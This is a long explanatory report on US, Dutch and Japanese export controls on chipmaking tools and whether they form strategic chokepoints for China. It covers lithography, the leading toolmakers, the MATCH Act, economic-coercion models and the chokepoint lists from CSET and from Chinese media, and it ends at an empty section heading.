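# Are US export restrictions on chipmaking tools a strategic chokepoint?

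## How advanced chips are made and what the United States restricts

The United States restricts the sale to China of the machines that make advanced computer chips, along with many of the parts, software and materials that chipmaking depends on. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important foreign machine builders, have their own restrictions. Officials and scholars call these inputs chokepoints, meaning roughly that China needs them, cannot soon replace them, and buys them from firms whose sales one government, or a few acting together, can block. The claim may be true of only some machines, so judging it has to start with what the machines do.

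The machines in a chip factory, or fab, are called chipmaking tools or, in much of the literature, semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME). *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts tools at 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, or between $7 billion and $16 billion. Some machines sell for $5–10 million each, and the most expensive for nearly $400 million.

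### From wafer to chip

Production starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fab builds many copies of the same circuit on the wafer's surface, then saws the wafer into small rectangles called dies. Mounting a die on a base and adding a protective cover completes the chip. A wafer can yield anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of dies, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an introduction published by the Dutch toolmaker ASML. The large processors that run AI models are near the low end of that range.

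Manufacturers build the circuit in layers, with transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above to connect them. To make one layer, a deposition machine first covers the wafer with a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor, depending on what the layer is for. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then uses ultraviolet light to project the layer's pattern from a mask, or reticle, onto the wafer, with lenses or mirrors shrinking the image. In the most common kind of photoresist, the light makes the exposed areas soluble, so a developing liquid can wash them away and leave the rest as a stencil.

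Etching comes next. Gases or liquid chemicals eat away the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare, transferring the pattern from the photoresist to the film. For some layers, the fab instead fires charged atoms into the exposed silicon to change how it conducts, a step called ion implantation. The machines used at different steps have to be compatible. *Overview of Lithography*, a textbook chapter, describes how fabs often bake the stencil a final time before either step so that vapour from the photoresist does not spoil the vacuum in the etching or implantation machine. Afterwards, the fab strips off the leftover photoresist and cleans the wafer. Inspection tools then look for defects and measure whether the new lines are the right width and line up with the layer below.

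To make an advanced chip, a fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers. Sources define a step differently, so IAPS counts hundreds of steps and Li counts thousands, spread over three months or more. A fab that lacks one kind of tool cannot finish a layer, however many of the other kinds it owns.

Small losses add up over a sequence this long. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Suppose a chip has 80 layers and each layer independently ruins one die in a hundred. The yield is then 0.99 to the 80th power, or about 45 percent. If each layer ruins only one die in a thousand, the yield is about 92 percent. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. A fab with second-best tools may therefore still make advanced chips, but it would get fewer working chips from each wafer, and each chip would cost more. A single working chip from such a fab does not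 show that the fab has a high yield or a large output.

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), such as 7 nm, then 5 nm, then 3 nm. A smaller number means a later generation with more transistors in the same area. The number once matched a real dimension on the chip, but it no longer does. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* reports that the company's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print features down to 13 nm. Chipmakers use those machines for the 3 nm node.

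### How finely a machine can print

Real dimensions follow from a short formula. Picture a row of parallel lines with gaps as wide as the lines. The pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, and half of it is the width of a single line. The smallest half-pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

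The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures how much of that light the machine's optics can collect and focus. The coefficient k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the photoresist and the mask design. Engineers have spent decades reducing k1, and ASML gives its physical lower limit as 0.25.

Two kinds of machine matter for most of the argument over China. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Without the water the aperture could not exceed 1; with it, as ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* explains, the best machines reach 1.35. EUV machines belong to the next generation. They use light of 13.5 nm, which they have to steer with mirrors because lenses would absorb it, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33. With k1 at 0.28 for the first and 0.32 for the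 second, both realistic values, the formula gives:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = about 40 nm
- Standard EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 = about 13 nm

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, but the mirrors collect much less of it than the older lenses do, so resolution improves only about threefold. *EUV lithography* (2014), a conference paper on an early ASML machine with the 0.33 aperture, reported dense lines at a half-pitch of 13 nm, which is consistent with that estimate. ASML has since raised the aperture to 0.55 on its newest EUV model, which would give a half-pitch of about 8 nm at the same k1.

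Better engineering of the older machine cannot close the gap in one exposure. Even at the k1 floor of 0.25, immersion DUV stops at about 36 nm, and printing 13 nm lines would require a k1 of 0.09. That floor applies only to a single exposure, and fabs can get below it with multi-patterning, which builds one layer from several exposures or from added deposition and etching steps. In the same 2014 tests, double patterning took the EUV machine down to 9 nm, equivalent to a k1 of 0.22. Fabs can apply the same technique to immersion DUV, though it adds steps and more chances to ruin a die. The formula is therefore a sound guide to what one exposure can print, but it overestimates the smallest feature size that a country without EUV can achieve.

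### Who makes the tools

American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominate the market for chipmaking tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put their combined share at over 90 percent in a policy brief written before the American rules of 2022. Five companies have much higher sales than the rest.

| Company | Home country | Best known for |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography; the only seller of EUV machines |
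| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, with a wide range of other tools, including ion implantation |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, and also deposition |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it; also etching and deposition |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |

Three of the five companies are American, but none of those three sells the lithography machines that print a chip's circuit patterns. ASML's main competitors in older lithography machines, Nikon and Canon, are Japanese. Washington therefore has to rely on other governments, or on its authority over the American technology inside foreign machines, to restrict the tool that matters most.

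### Restrictions on tools and restrictions on chips

American policy restricts both finished chips and the tools used to make them, which public debate often conflates. Restrictions on finished chips, such as Nvidia's AI processors, limit the computing power that Chinese companies can buy. Restrictions on tools limit what Chinese fabs can make. A shipment of processors adds computing power within weeks and then ages, while a lithography machine takes time to install but can produce wafers for many years.

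The two policies support each other. CSET reasoned that without imported tools, China could not make advanced chips and would have to buy them from the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, which could then refuse to sell. A ban on chip sales without limits on tools would give Chinese fabs both a captive market and the means to supply it. Because either policy could cause a shortage of AI processors in China, a shortage alone is weak evidence that the tool restrictions work. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data, falls between the two groups because it is both a finished chip and an input to a larger product.

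IAPS distinguishes restrictions on chipmaking tools by item, buyer and use. Some machines, including EUV, need a US Commerce Department licence for sale to any Chinese buyer. For some buyers, such as the technology company Huawei, every tool needs a licence. Some uses, chiefly making advanced AI chips or chipmaking tools, also require a licence for machines that sellers could otherwise ship freely. The same older machine may be legal to sell to one Chinese fab and illegal to sell to another, so it is unreliable to describe a tool simply as "banned" or "allowed".

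Congress is considering whether to put more of these controls into statute. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would press allied governments to match American restrictions on tools. It would direct American officials to seek countrywide controls from allies, which limit sales to anyone in the target country, and a refusal to supply or service tools at certain fabs. An administration can currently tighten or loosen the rules largely as it pleases, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as Congress's first major attempt to write such controls into law.

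Congress has narrowed the bill. Lawmakers dropped a countrywide ban on one class of etching machine after industry objected, although *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* (Tom's Hardware) notes that Chinese chipmakers already could not legally buy those machines. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026 supporters were trying to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced. The defence text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December includes a version of the bill. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), former White House official Chris McGuire calls that version softer than the original but says it would still block several critical tools that sellers may currently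 export to China. The defence text also contains separate measures on finished chips, including new powers for Congress over exports and a requirement that companies track their chips to deter smuggling. The House had not yet voted when the text was released.

### The main steps so far

Japan's rules took effect more than nine months after the American rules of October 2022, and the Dutch rules almost eleven months after. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, a paper supporting the bill from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says such delays give Chinese firms time to stockpile tools.

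- 2019: The Dutch government, under pressure from the first Trump administration, blocks sales of EUV machines to China.
- 7 October 2022: The United States announces broad restrictions on advanced chips and on the tools to make them.
- 23 July and 1 September 2023: Japanese and then Dutch restrictions on advanced tools take effect.
- 2 December 2024: The United States adds more types of tools, HBM and 140 more companies and other entities to its restrictions.
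- 30 October 2025: Presidents Trump and Xi agree a trade truce, under which each side suspends some of its newest export restrictions for a year.
- 2 April 2026: Representative Michael Baumgartner introduces the MATCH Act in the House; a softened version enters the defence bill in December.

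## What makes an input a strategic chokepoint

The term "chokepoint" has no agreed definition, and which chipmaking inputs count as one depends on the definition. Much of the scholarly debate starts from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), which explains how states use economic networks to coerce others. This account fits bank payments better than factory machines, so later writers have had to adapt it.

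### Hubs and the states that control them

Earlier research on economic pressure mostly studied pairs of countries. A country has leverage over another that relies on it for a good and has no other supplier. Farrell and Newman studied whole networks. A network's nodes are its members, such as banks or internet exchanges. In many global networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest.

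Hubs form for ordinary commercial reasons. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has many connections. Some services become more useful as more people join, and large providers often have lower costs than small ones. Firms at the centre also see more of the business and learn faster, so others seek them out. Once a hub exists, a challenger has to offer something better and persuade many users to switch at about the same time.

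SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, grew this way. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and each new member had given the others another reason to stay. The founders wanted faster and more secure messages and had no plan to give any government a means of pressure.

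A state that controls a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which is called the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect. Restrictions on chipmaking tools rely on the chokepoint effect.

To monitor other countries through a hub or cut them off from it, a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to give it orders. The United States and its allies had both in bank payments, so they could monitor transactions and cut countries off. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through American companies, and American intelligence agencies collected a great deal of it, but Washington had no legal means of making those companies shut other countries out. Having a hub on its territory is not enough for a state to control it. European governments had SWIFT on theirs, but their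 financial regulation was so fragmented that they could direct SWIFT only when every member state agreed on sanctions.

When the hubs are in several countries, those countries' governments have to act together. This applies to chipmaking tools, because the leading makers are American, Dutch and Japanese. Farrell and Newman also rule out some markets as chokepoints. Oil, for example, has too many sellers for any one government to cut off a buyer.

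### Why machines differ from payment networks

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) warns that analysts stretch the concept of weaponized interdependence to cover disputes that have little to do with hubs, which attracts attention and inflates threats. Drezner stresses that a country can leave a two-country relationship more easily than a system that everyone uses. By that standard, much of what commentators call weaponized interdependence is ordinary dependence on a seller.

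A more serious objection for chipmaking is that the network account is less suited to physical goods. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, but a fab with films to etch would need an etching machine even if no other fab owned one. *Technology and Economic Statecraft* accepts the network account for SWIFT and the internet, but proposes that a chokepoint in goods is a point where a state has leverage over an input that a task cannot continue without. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains* makes a similar case from the American campaign against Huawei, in which Washington tried to use as leverage both chipmaking tools and electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design and check chips. It recommends value-chain analysis, which traces who supplies what at each stage of production, rather than mapping network connections.

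SWIFT's position rests largely on its number of users, so a toolmaker's chokepoint would have to last for some other reason, such as know-how or the cost of catching up. Drezner observes that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption, which favours the incumbent toolmakers. But a determined state can pay those costs, whereas it cannot easily order the world's banks to change networks.

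A state's position in one part of the chip supply chain can also expose it in another. In *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Beaumier and Cartwright (2024) divide the chain into four linked networks, including design, raw materials and manufacturing equipment, and show that positions in them interact to create opportunities and vulnerabilities. For instance, a country with strong toolmakers but weak mineral refining can deny other countries its machines and then run short of materials. Farrell later describes the same danger in *The Weaponized World Economy*, arguing that the United States used chokepoints unilaterally for over two decades and now has to defend itself against powers that have their own.

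Proof that a government can cut off access to a machine is only part of the case for calling that machine a chokepoint. The case also depends on what the loss does to the target. According to *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026), the network account has no theory of how outside pressure works through a target's internal systems to produce a policy outcome. For chipmaking tools, the unexplained step is more often industrial than political. A fab that loses access to a machine may still use older machines differently, buy from another supplier or accept a lower yield.

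### Two definitions written for chips

Saif Khan's 2021 policy brief for CSET defines the chokepoints in China's chip supply as inputs that are necessary to produce advanced chips and are, for now, available only from the United States and its allies. An input can be anything a chipmaker needs, including materials and software. It stops being a chokepoint as soon as someone outside those countries can supply it.

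The MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to copy American restrictions on tools, defines chokepoints more narrowly and by a different standard. The April 2026 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), requires a chokepoint to be a chipmaking tool or a component of one. American export law must already cover the item or be capable of covering it. American officials must also determine that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State may designate others from an existing list.

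Whether photoresist counts as a chokepoint depends on the definition. CSET includes advanced photoresists among its chokepoints because fabs cannot print patterns without them and, in 2021, only allied suppliers could provide them. The bill's definition covers only tools and their parts, so it excludes photoresist, which is a chemical, however much China depends on it. The bill's list is therefore not a full inventory of Chinese weaknesses.

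The two definitions would also give different results for an imperfect substitute. Suppose a Chinese firm began to sell an etching machine that was slower and caused more defects than the market leader's. Etching machines would no longer be available only from the United States and its allies, so they would stop being a chokepoint under the CSET definition. Under the bill's definition, they would remain one until the Chinese version was comparable and in high-volume production. The results would also differ if a neutral country began to sell a good machine, because the bill's test covers only production in countries of concern. The bill's standard is better at excluding prototypes as substitutes, but under it a tool can still count as a chokepoint after China has found an adequate way to do without it.

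The bill automatically defines some equipment as a chokepoint, and that legal label would still apply even if a Chinese firm matched the market leader. This equipment includes tools that already need a licence for any destination in a country of concern under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to approve them. It also includes the equipment in several existing export-control categories.

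Neither definition specifies how long China must be unable to replace the input. Wilse-Samson's *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* includes the time needed to replace the input as one of four conditions, along with concentrated production, difficult substitution and importance to other industries. Stockpiles and emergency measures can cover the gap if a country can build an alternative in months, but not if it needs a decade.

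### How much of the supply a state must control

Edward Fishman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just a leading market share. His examples are the dollar, which is used in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions; Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the AI chip market; and China, which refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. A model by three economists gives a reason for such a high threshold.

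In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) treat power as the loss a target would suffer if a dominant country cut it off. That loss limits what the dominant country can demand, because the target will refuse any demand that would hurt it more than being cut off. The size of the loss depends mostly on the share of supply that the dominant country or its coalition controls and on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. The easier it is for a buyer to switch between suppliers' versions of an input, the higher σ is.

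The model uses a standard form called constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Suppose a buyer uses n versions of an input, all equally useful and all with the same price p. With σ above 1, the cost of one unit of the combined input is

cost = p × n^(−1/(σ − 1))

More versions lower the cost, because each does some jobs better than the others. If a government withholds a share s of the versions, n × (1 − s) remain. Dividing the new cost by the old one removes p and n:

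new cost / old cost = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for financial services. With those values, the buyer's cost rises by these multiples:

| Share withheld | Easy to substitute (σ = 6) | Hard to substitute (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2.51 | 367 |

Withholding half of an easily substituted input raises the cost by 15 percent, which many buyers could absorb, but withholding 99 percent of a hard-to-substitute input raises it 367-fold, so in practice the buyer goes without it.

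The last few percent matter so much because the cost depends on how much supply is left. Withholding 90 percent leaves a tenth of the original supply, and withholding 99 percent leaves a hundredth. With σ at 6, each tenfold reduction multiplies the cost by 1.58, so going from 90 to 99 percent raises the cost by the same proportion as going from zero to 90.

Even a small loss of control can therefore greatly reduce a coalition's power. With σ at 1.78, the multiple falls from 19 to about 8 when the coalition's control slips from 90 to 80 percent. The supplier who picks up those ten points gains little power, because withholding them could raise the buyer's cost by only about 14 percent. Clayton and colleagues also conclude that a modest alternative can free a target from much of a coalition's pressure without making it equally dependent on someone new.

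The formula in the worked example is the same as the one in the authors' model for the price of a basket of foreign inputs. Their full measure of power also allows the target to switch to domestic inputs, and this changes the picture considerably. They assume that domestic and foreign inputs substitute for each other half as easily as foreign inputs do among themselves, which gives an elasticity of 3 for goods. For a country that spends half its budget for an input on imports, the cost multiple becomes

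new cost / old cost = [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s)^0.4]^(−1/2)

With a working domestic industry, losing 90 percent of the foreign supply raises the cost by 20 percent, losing 99 percent raises it by 31 percent, and losing all of it raises it by 41 percent. In the simpler formula, the increase has no upper limit. Losing the last tenth of the foreign supply still adds slightly more to the cost than losing the first nine tenths. The increase is limited only when the elasticity of substitution between domestic and foreign inputs is above 1, and making more domestic machines does not limit it if those machines cannot do the job.

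None of these numbers is an estimate for chipmaking tools. The paper's main calculations use 2019 data and divide each economy into finance and everything else, which puts lithography machines in the same category as food and clothing. The paper acknowledges that broad categories can hide dominance in particular inputs. A fab cannot replace a missing lithography machine with more etching machines, so the relevant share is of machines that can do the same job. CSET's figure of over 90 percent for American, Japanese and Dutch firms covers all chipmaking tools, and it could hide a complete monopoly in one type of machine and a healthy Chinese competitor in another.

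The model also covers only the medium run, after firms have rearranged their purchases. It leaves out how long new capacity takes to build, which the paper defers to later work. A supplier with a 1 percent share that can double its output every year is a bigger threat to a restriction than one with a 5 percent share that cannot expand. Higher costs also don't always reduce output. A government that wants chips for military reasons may pay two and a half times the normal price for machines, and China already subsidises its chip industry heavily.

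Economists also disagree about what such models should explain. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) objects that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger take a dominant country's ability to inflict damage as given, without asking where in the trade network it comes from. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's earlier paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), identifies another source of power, a state's ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. If a government can withhold a machine, its spare parts and the software that runs it together, a substitute for any one of them helps the target much less.

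### Six tests

An input is a chokepoint if the target needs it and cannot soon replace it, and if one state or coalition can cut off the target's supply. Five tests show whether an input meets this definition, and a sixth shows whether using the chokepoint is worthwhile.

1. Necessity. Could a fab make the chips in question, at a useful yield and volume, without the input? The answer depends on the chip. A tool may be essential at 3 nm and merely convenient at 7 nm.
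2. Concentration. What share of the machines or materials that can do the same job comes from outside the coalition, including from the target's own firms? A high combined share for the coalition means little if the remaining supplier can expand quickly.
3. Time to replace. How many years would pass before the target had a substitute in regular production? Announcements and prototypes make this period look shorter than it is.
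4. Legal control. Which governments can lawfully stop the sale, and have they all done so? If three countries make a tool and two restrict it, buyers can turn to the third.
5. Enforceability. Can those governments detect and stop smuggling, resale and purchases through front companies? Machines that a fab stockpiled before the rules took effect also weaken the restriction, at least until they need parts or repairs.
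6. Gain net of retaliation. Does the restriction advance the restricting side's aims by more than it costs in lost sales, strained alliances and countermeasures?

The ballpoint pen shows how easily people misjudge whether an input is necessary and how long it takes to replace. In 2011 China's science ministry began a project to end the country's dependence on imported pen tips. The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese industry, reports that a state steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan, and its share price rose by nearly 30 percent. Pen makers were reluctant to use the new tips, which worked poorly with their Swiss machine tools and were not easily compatible with their imported ink. China reportedly still imports 80 percent of its ballpoints. The successful prototype had not replaced the foreign product, but no one had shown that depending on imports gave a foreign government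 useful leverage either.

### What "strategic" adds to "painful"

The pen tips would fail the sixth test even if a foreign government could cut off the whole supply, because the shortage would not advance any of that government's aims. Wilse-Samson puts American imports of coffee and bananas in the same class, because losing them would annoy many people but would not cripple infrastructure or the military. A restriction on chipmaking tools is strategic only if it limits something that affects the stated American aim of keeping as large a lead as possible, such as the number of advanced AI processors that China can make. A fall in a Chinese company's profits is at most indirect evidence of such a limit.

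*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* adopts the political scientist David Baldwin's principle that analysts should judge an economic measure against what would have happened without it, and against the other measures a government could have used. Full compliance almost never happens, so its absence does not prove failure. Similarly, a Chinese fab that keeps advancing may still be well behind where it would have been without the restriction, and any difficulties it has may have other causes.

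In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecom company ZTE off from American technology. The ban threatened to bankrupt ZTE, an outcome that Drezner says the Trump administration had neither expected nor intended. The ban also appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers, according to Farrell and Newman. The Asymmetric traces a wider Chinese campaign against chokepoints to the ZTE ban and to similar US action against Huawei in 2019. China's main science-funding body launched an emergency project on the problem, and state media published a list of 35 technologies in which China urgently needed to reduce its dependence.

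China had a comparable experience when it withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010. It appeared to get what it wanted, but Drezner judges that the restriction weakened its leverage in the long term. Clayton and colleagues show how this can happen with a model in which countries that expect coercion invest in alternatives. A dominant state can therefore sometimes preserve more power by committing itself to restraint. A government that only threatens to cut off supply keeps its customers, but an outright ban, such as the one on EUV sales to China, gives the customer a strong reason to develop a replacement. The ban's value then depends on how much it denies the target in the meantime.

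## Which inputs the supply-chain studies identify

Most attempts to find the chokepoints in chipmaking start from market shares, calculated from companies' reported sales, because nobody reports how hard a product would be to replace. Researchers divide the supply chain into products, work out which countries' firms sell each one, and look for products that China lacks. Their lists all include lithography machines and design software, but differ on much else.

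### CSET's map and Khan's list

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) mapped the industry in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, and their map became the basis of a dataset CSET still updates. They used mostly 2019 data and credited each company's sales to the country of its headquarters. They estimated that fabrication adds 38 percent of the value of finished chips, design 30 percent, the tools used in fabs 15 percent and EDA (chip design) software 1.5 percent. By their estimate, American firms contribute 39 percent of the total value, firms from allied countries 53 percent and Chinese firms 6 percent.

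A segment's market value is a poor guide to the leverage it gives. EDA software is one of the smallest segments, but American firms had 96 percent of its sales, and no one can lay out a chip with billions of transistors by hand. So Khan and colleagues also rated each country's abilities in dozens of narrower products, on a four-level scale from internationally competitive to minimal or none. They called a product a chokepoint if China was in the bottom two levels. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, informed by the market data.

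A companion brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), lists about 25 chokepoints, 15 of them tools. For each, it gives the smallest group of countries that would have to act together to deny it. The United States could not deny any of the tools alone. Denying EUV machines would require the Netherlands, and denying immersion DUV machines would require the Netherlands and Japan. Denying atomic layer etching tools, which remove material one layer of atoms at a time, would require the United States, Japan and Britain. The only entries the United States could deny alone are EDA software and the licensed designs for three kinds of processor.

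The two papers, published in the same month, differ on chemical mechanical planarization (CMP) tools, which polish each layer of a chip flat before the next is added. The map rates China's ability to make these tools as moderate and growing, while Khan's list includes them as a chokepoint. Later data support the map's assessment. CSET reported in 2025 that China's share of the CMP market rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it from one company, Hwatsing.

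### Khan's decision tree

Khan also set out the order in which governments should use these chokepoints. The first decision is at which node to stop China. A threshold at an older node denies China more tools, but toolmakers lose more sales, and it covers tools that China is closer to making itself.

| Deny inputs for nodes at or below | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese tool purchases affected (2021 projection) | Khan's expectation |
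|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective at first, since China already had many such fabs |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than 2 times | None | Long-lasting, but perhaps too limited to matter |

Khan preferred 28 or 16 nm. The next choice is which inputs to withhold, and here the tree branches.

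The simplest branch restricts only lithography, because a fab that cannot get a lithography machine for a given node has no reason to buy the other tools for that production line. Khan expected the existing Dutch ban on EUV sales to hold China at 7 nm, and a ban on immersion machines to prevent new fabs at 28 nm and below. Khan would also have kept restrictions on slower machines that draw patterns without a mask, because those machines could make small batches of military chips. The weaknesses of this branch were that the Dutch might refuse to go further, and that China could invest billions of dollars a year in lithography while importing everything else. Khan thought a commercial Chinese EUV machine was at least a decade away and might never arrive, but did not rule out a surprise.

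If the Dutch refused, the United States and Japan could withhold other tools, such as those for atomic layer etching, ion implantation and inspection. Khan expected this to achieve less, because China's best prospects were in these tools and the restriction might not last as long. Many of them also work at several nodes, so officials would have to judge each buyer's fab as well as the machine. Khan did not think buyers would divert machines from old fabs to advanced ones, since the machines are room-sized and fragile, and usually need the seller's help to install.

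Restricting both groups of tools was the most complex option and also a form of insurance. American companies would lose sales alongside Dutch and Japanese ones, which might persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to join. China would have to replace every kind of tool at once, and Khan thought Beijing might balk at the expense and keep importing chips.

Restricting materials takes effect faster than restricting machines. Withholding machines mainly prevents new fabs, while existing ones keep running until their equipment wears out. Fabs use up photoresist continually, so cutting it off would reduce the output of those already in operation. Khan grouped photoresist with photomasks, which carry each layer's pattern, and with the machines that make photomasks.

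Khan considered two separate ways to restrict chip design software. The first involves the process design kit, a file in which a fab describes its manufacturing process so that design-software companies can adapt their software to that fab. If American companies stopped accepting kits from advanced Chinese fabs, no one could design chips for those fabs and they would be unusable. Export law might not be enough to achieve this, because the information goes from China to the American company and may never go back. The second option was to deny the software to Chinese chip designers. Khan kept that in reserve in case the restrictions on fabs failed, because it would cost American firms revenue and designers could pirate software they already had.

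The tree relied on China neglecting its toolmakers. Khan calculated that 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in subsidies went to fabs and only 8 percent to tools and materials, and inferred that China would still need foreign machines even if its fabs succeeded. Beijing has since given toolmakers higher priority. CSET reports that the second phase of China's national chip fund was the main source of investment in them. It also reports that Chinese analysts expect equipment to remain a priority in the third phase, which is to invest over $47 billion across the industry.

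Khan would have restricted finished chips only after the restrictions on fabs or designers had worked, and then only for military and other dangerous uses. The United States restricted chips in October 2022 without waiting for that. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS read the October rules as using four linked chokepoints at once: high-end AI chips, American design software, American chipmaking tools, and the American components inside tools. Each of the last three blocks a way around the one before it. A country that cannot buy AI chips may try to design its own, then manufacture them, and finally build the machines that make them. Khan's list has no entry for components, although the text of the brief recommends restricting the mirrors and lasers inside EUV machines.

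### Studies of fragile supply chains

Other researchers have looked for concentration because they worry about earthquakes and shortages. The best-known count comes from Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), writing for Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade body. They found more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region had at least 65 percent of the world market. At least 38 of these were types of chipmaking tool.

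The figure of 50 counts any region's dominance over everyone else, not only weaknesses that Washington can use against China. Taiwan's 92 percent of fab capacity below 10 nm, for example, exposes American chip designers as much as Chinese ones. The SIA's members sell to China, so it has a stake in the study's warning to governments against broad unilateral restrictions. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) repeat the count in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. They expect new fabs to spread production across more countries by 2032, but think meaningful diversification will be hard in tools and EDA software, where a few specialised vendors dominate.

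The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry in each country buys from every other. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* examines the chain segment by segment and finds critical inputs heavily concentrated in particular regions. An OECD database of chip factories shows that five economies have most of the world's capacity. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* uses trade statistics and finds that nine countries dominate trade in materials and equipment.

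Data on purchases and trade flows are good for tracing how a shortage would spread. They are much worse at finding chokepoints, because they measure spending and an essential input can be cheap. A newer method has another limitation, which is that it records what companies worry about. In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract risks from the public documents of five companies, and trade restrictions ranked highest. Three of the companies make chips, one sells gases and one sells wafers, but none makes the tools that the US restrictions cover.

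These studies rarely support the idea that one side holds all the leverage. In *The Semiconductor Value Chain*, Kleinhans and Baisakova (2020) found choke points at so many levels that hardly any country could claim to be self-reliant.

### China's list of 35 technologies

The state media list of 35 technologies came from a 2018 series of articles in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The Chinese term for the technologies literally means "stranglehold". CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* gives the whole list. Most of the entries, such as aircraft engine nacelles, bearings for tunnelling machines and separators for lithium batteries, have nothing to do with chips. Four plainly concern chipmaking: lithography machines, microchips, EDA software and high-end photoresists. A few others, such as radio-frequency components and electron microscopes, are closely related.

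The newspaper and Khan therefore agree on lithography, design software and photoresist. But the newspaper's 35 technologies do not include separate entries for etching, deposition or ion implantation, which account for several of Khan's chokepoints. The journalists chose one technology per article and did not need to cover every tool in a fab, so the omission is weak evidence that China felt secure about those machines.

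The articles put much of the blame on China's own industry. Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and university breakthroughs frequently failed to become products. CSET notes that this does not fit the view that Chinese firms closely follow Beijing's plans. It also suggests that a ban could help Chinese suppliers by cutting off the foreign components their customers prefer.

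According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Beijing's 2015 roadmap for replacing imported tools called for domestic firms to supply half of the process equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips, and half of the 90 nm lithography machines, before 2020.

The articles claimed progress on many of the 35 entries, and later claims that China has "overcome" one need to be checked as carefully as the pen-tip example. Lithography, the first entry, is the easiest to check, and judging by market share, China had not overcome it by 2024. In CSET's translation of the 2018 series, the best Chinese machine is described as working at 90 nm, about the level of a computer processor from 2004. In 2024 Chinese firms still had a negligible share of the world lithography market, and only 4 percent of the market for i-line machines, an old type used for simple chips.

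### How the method changes the answer

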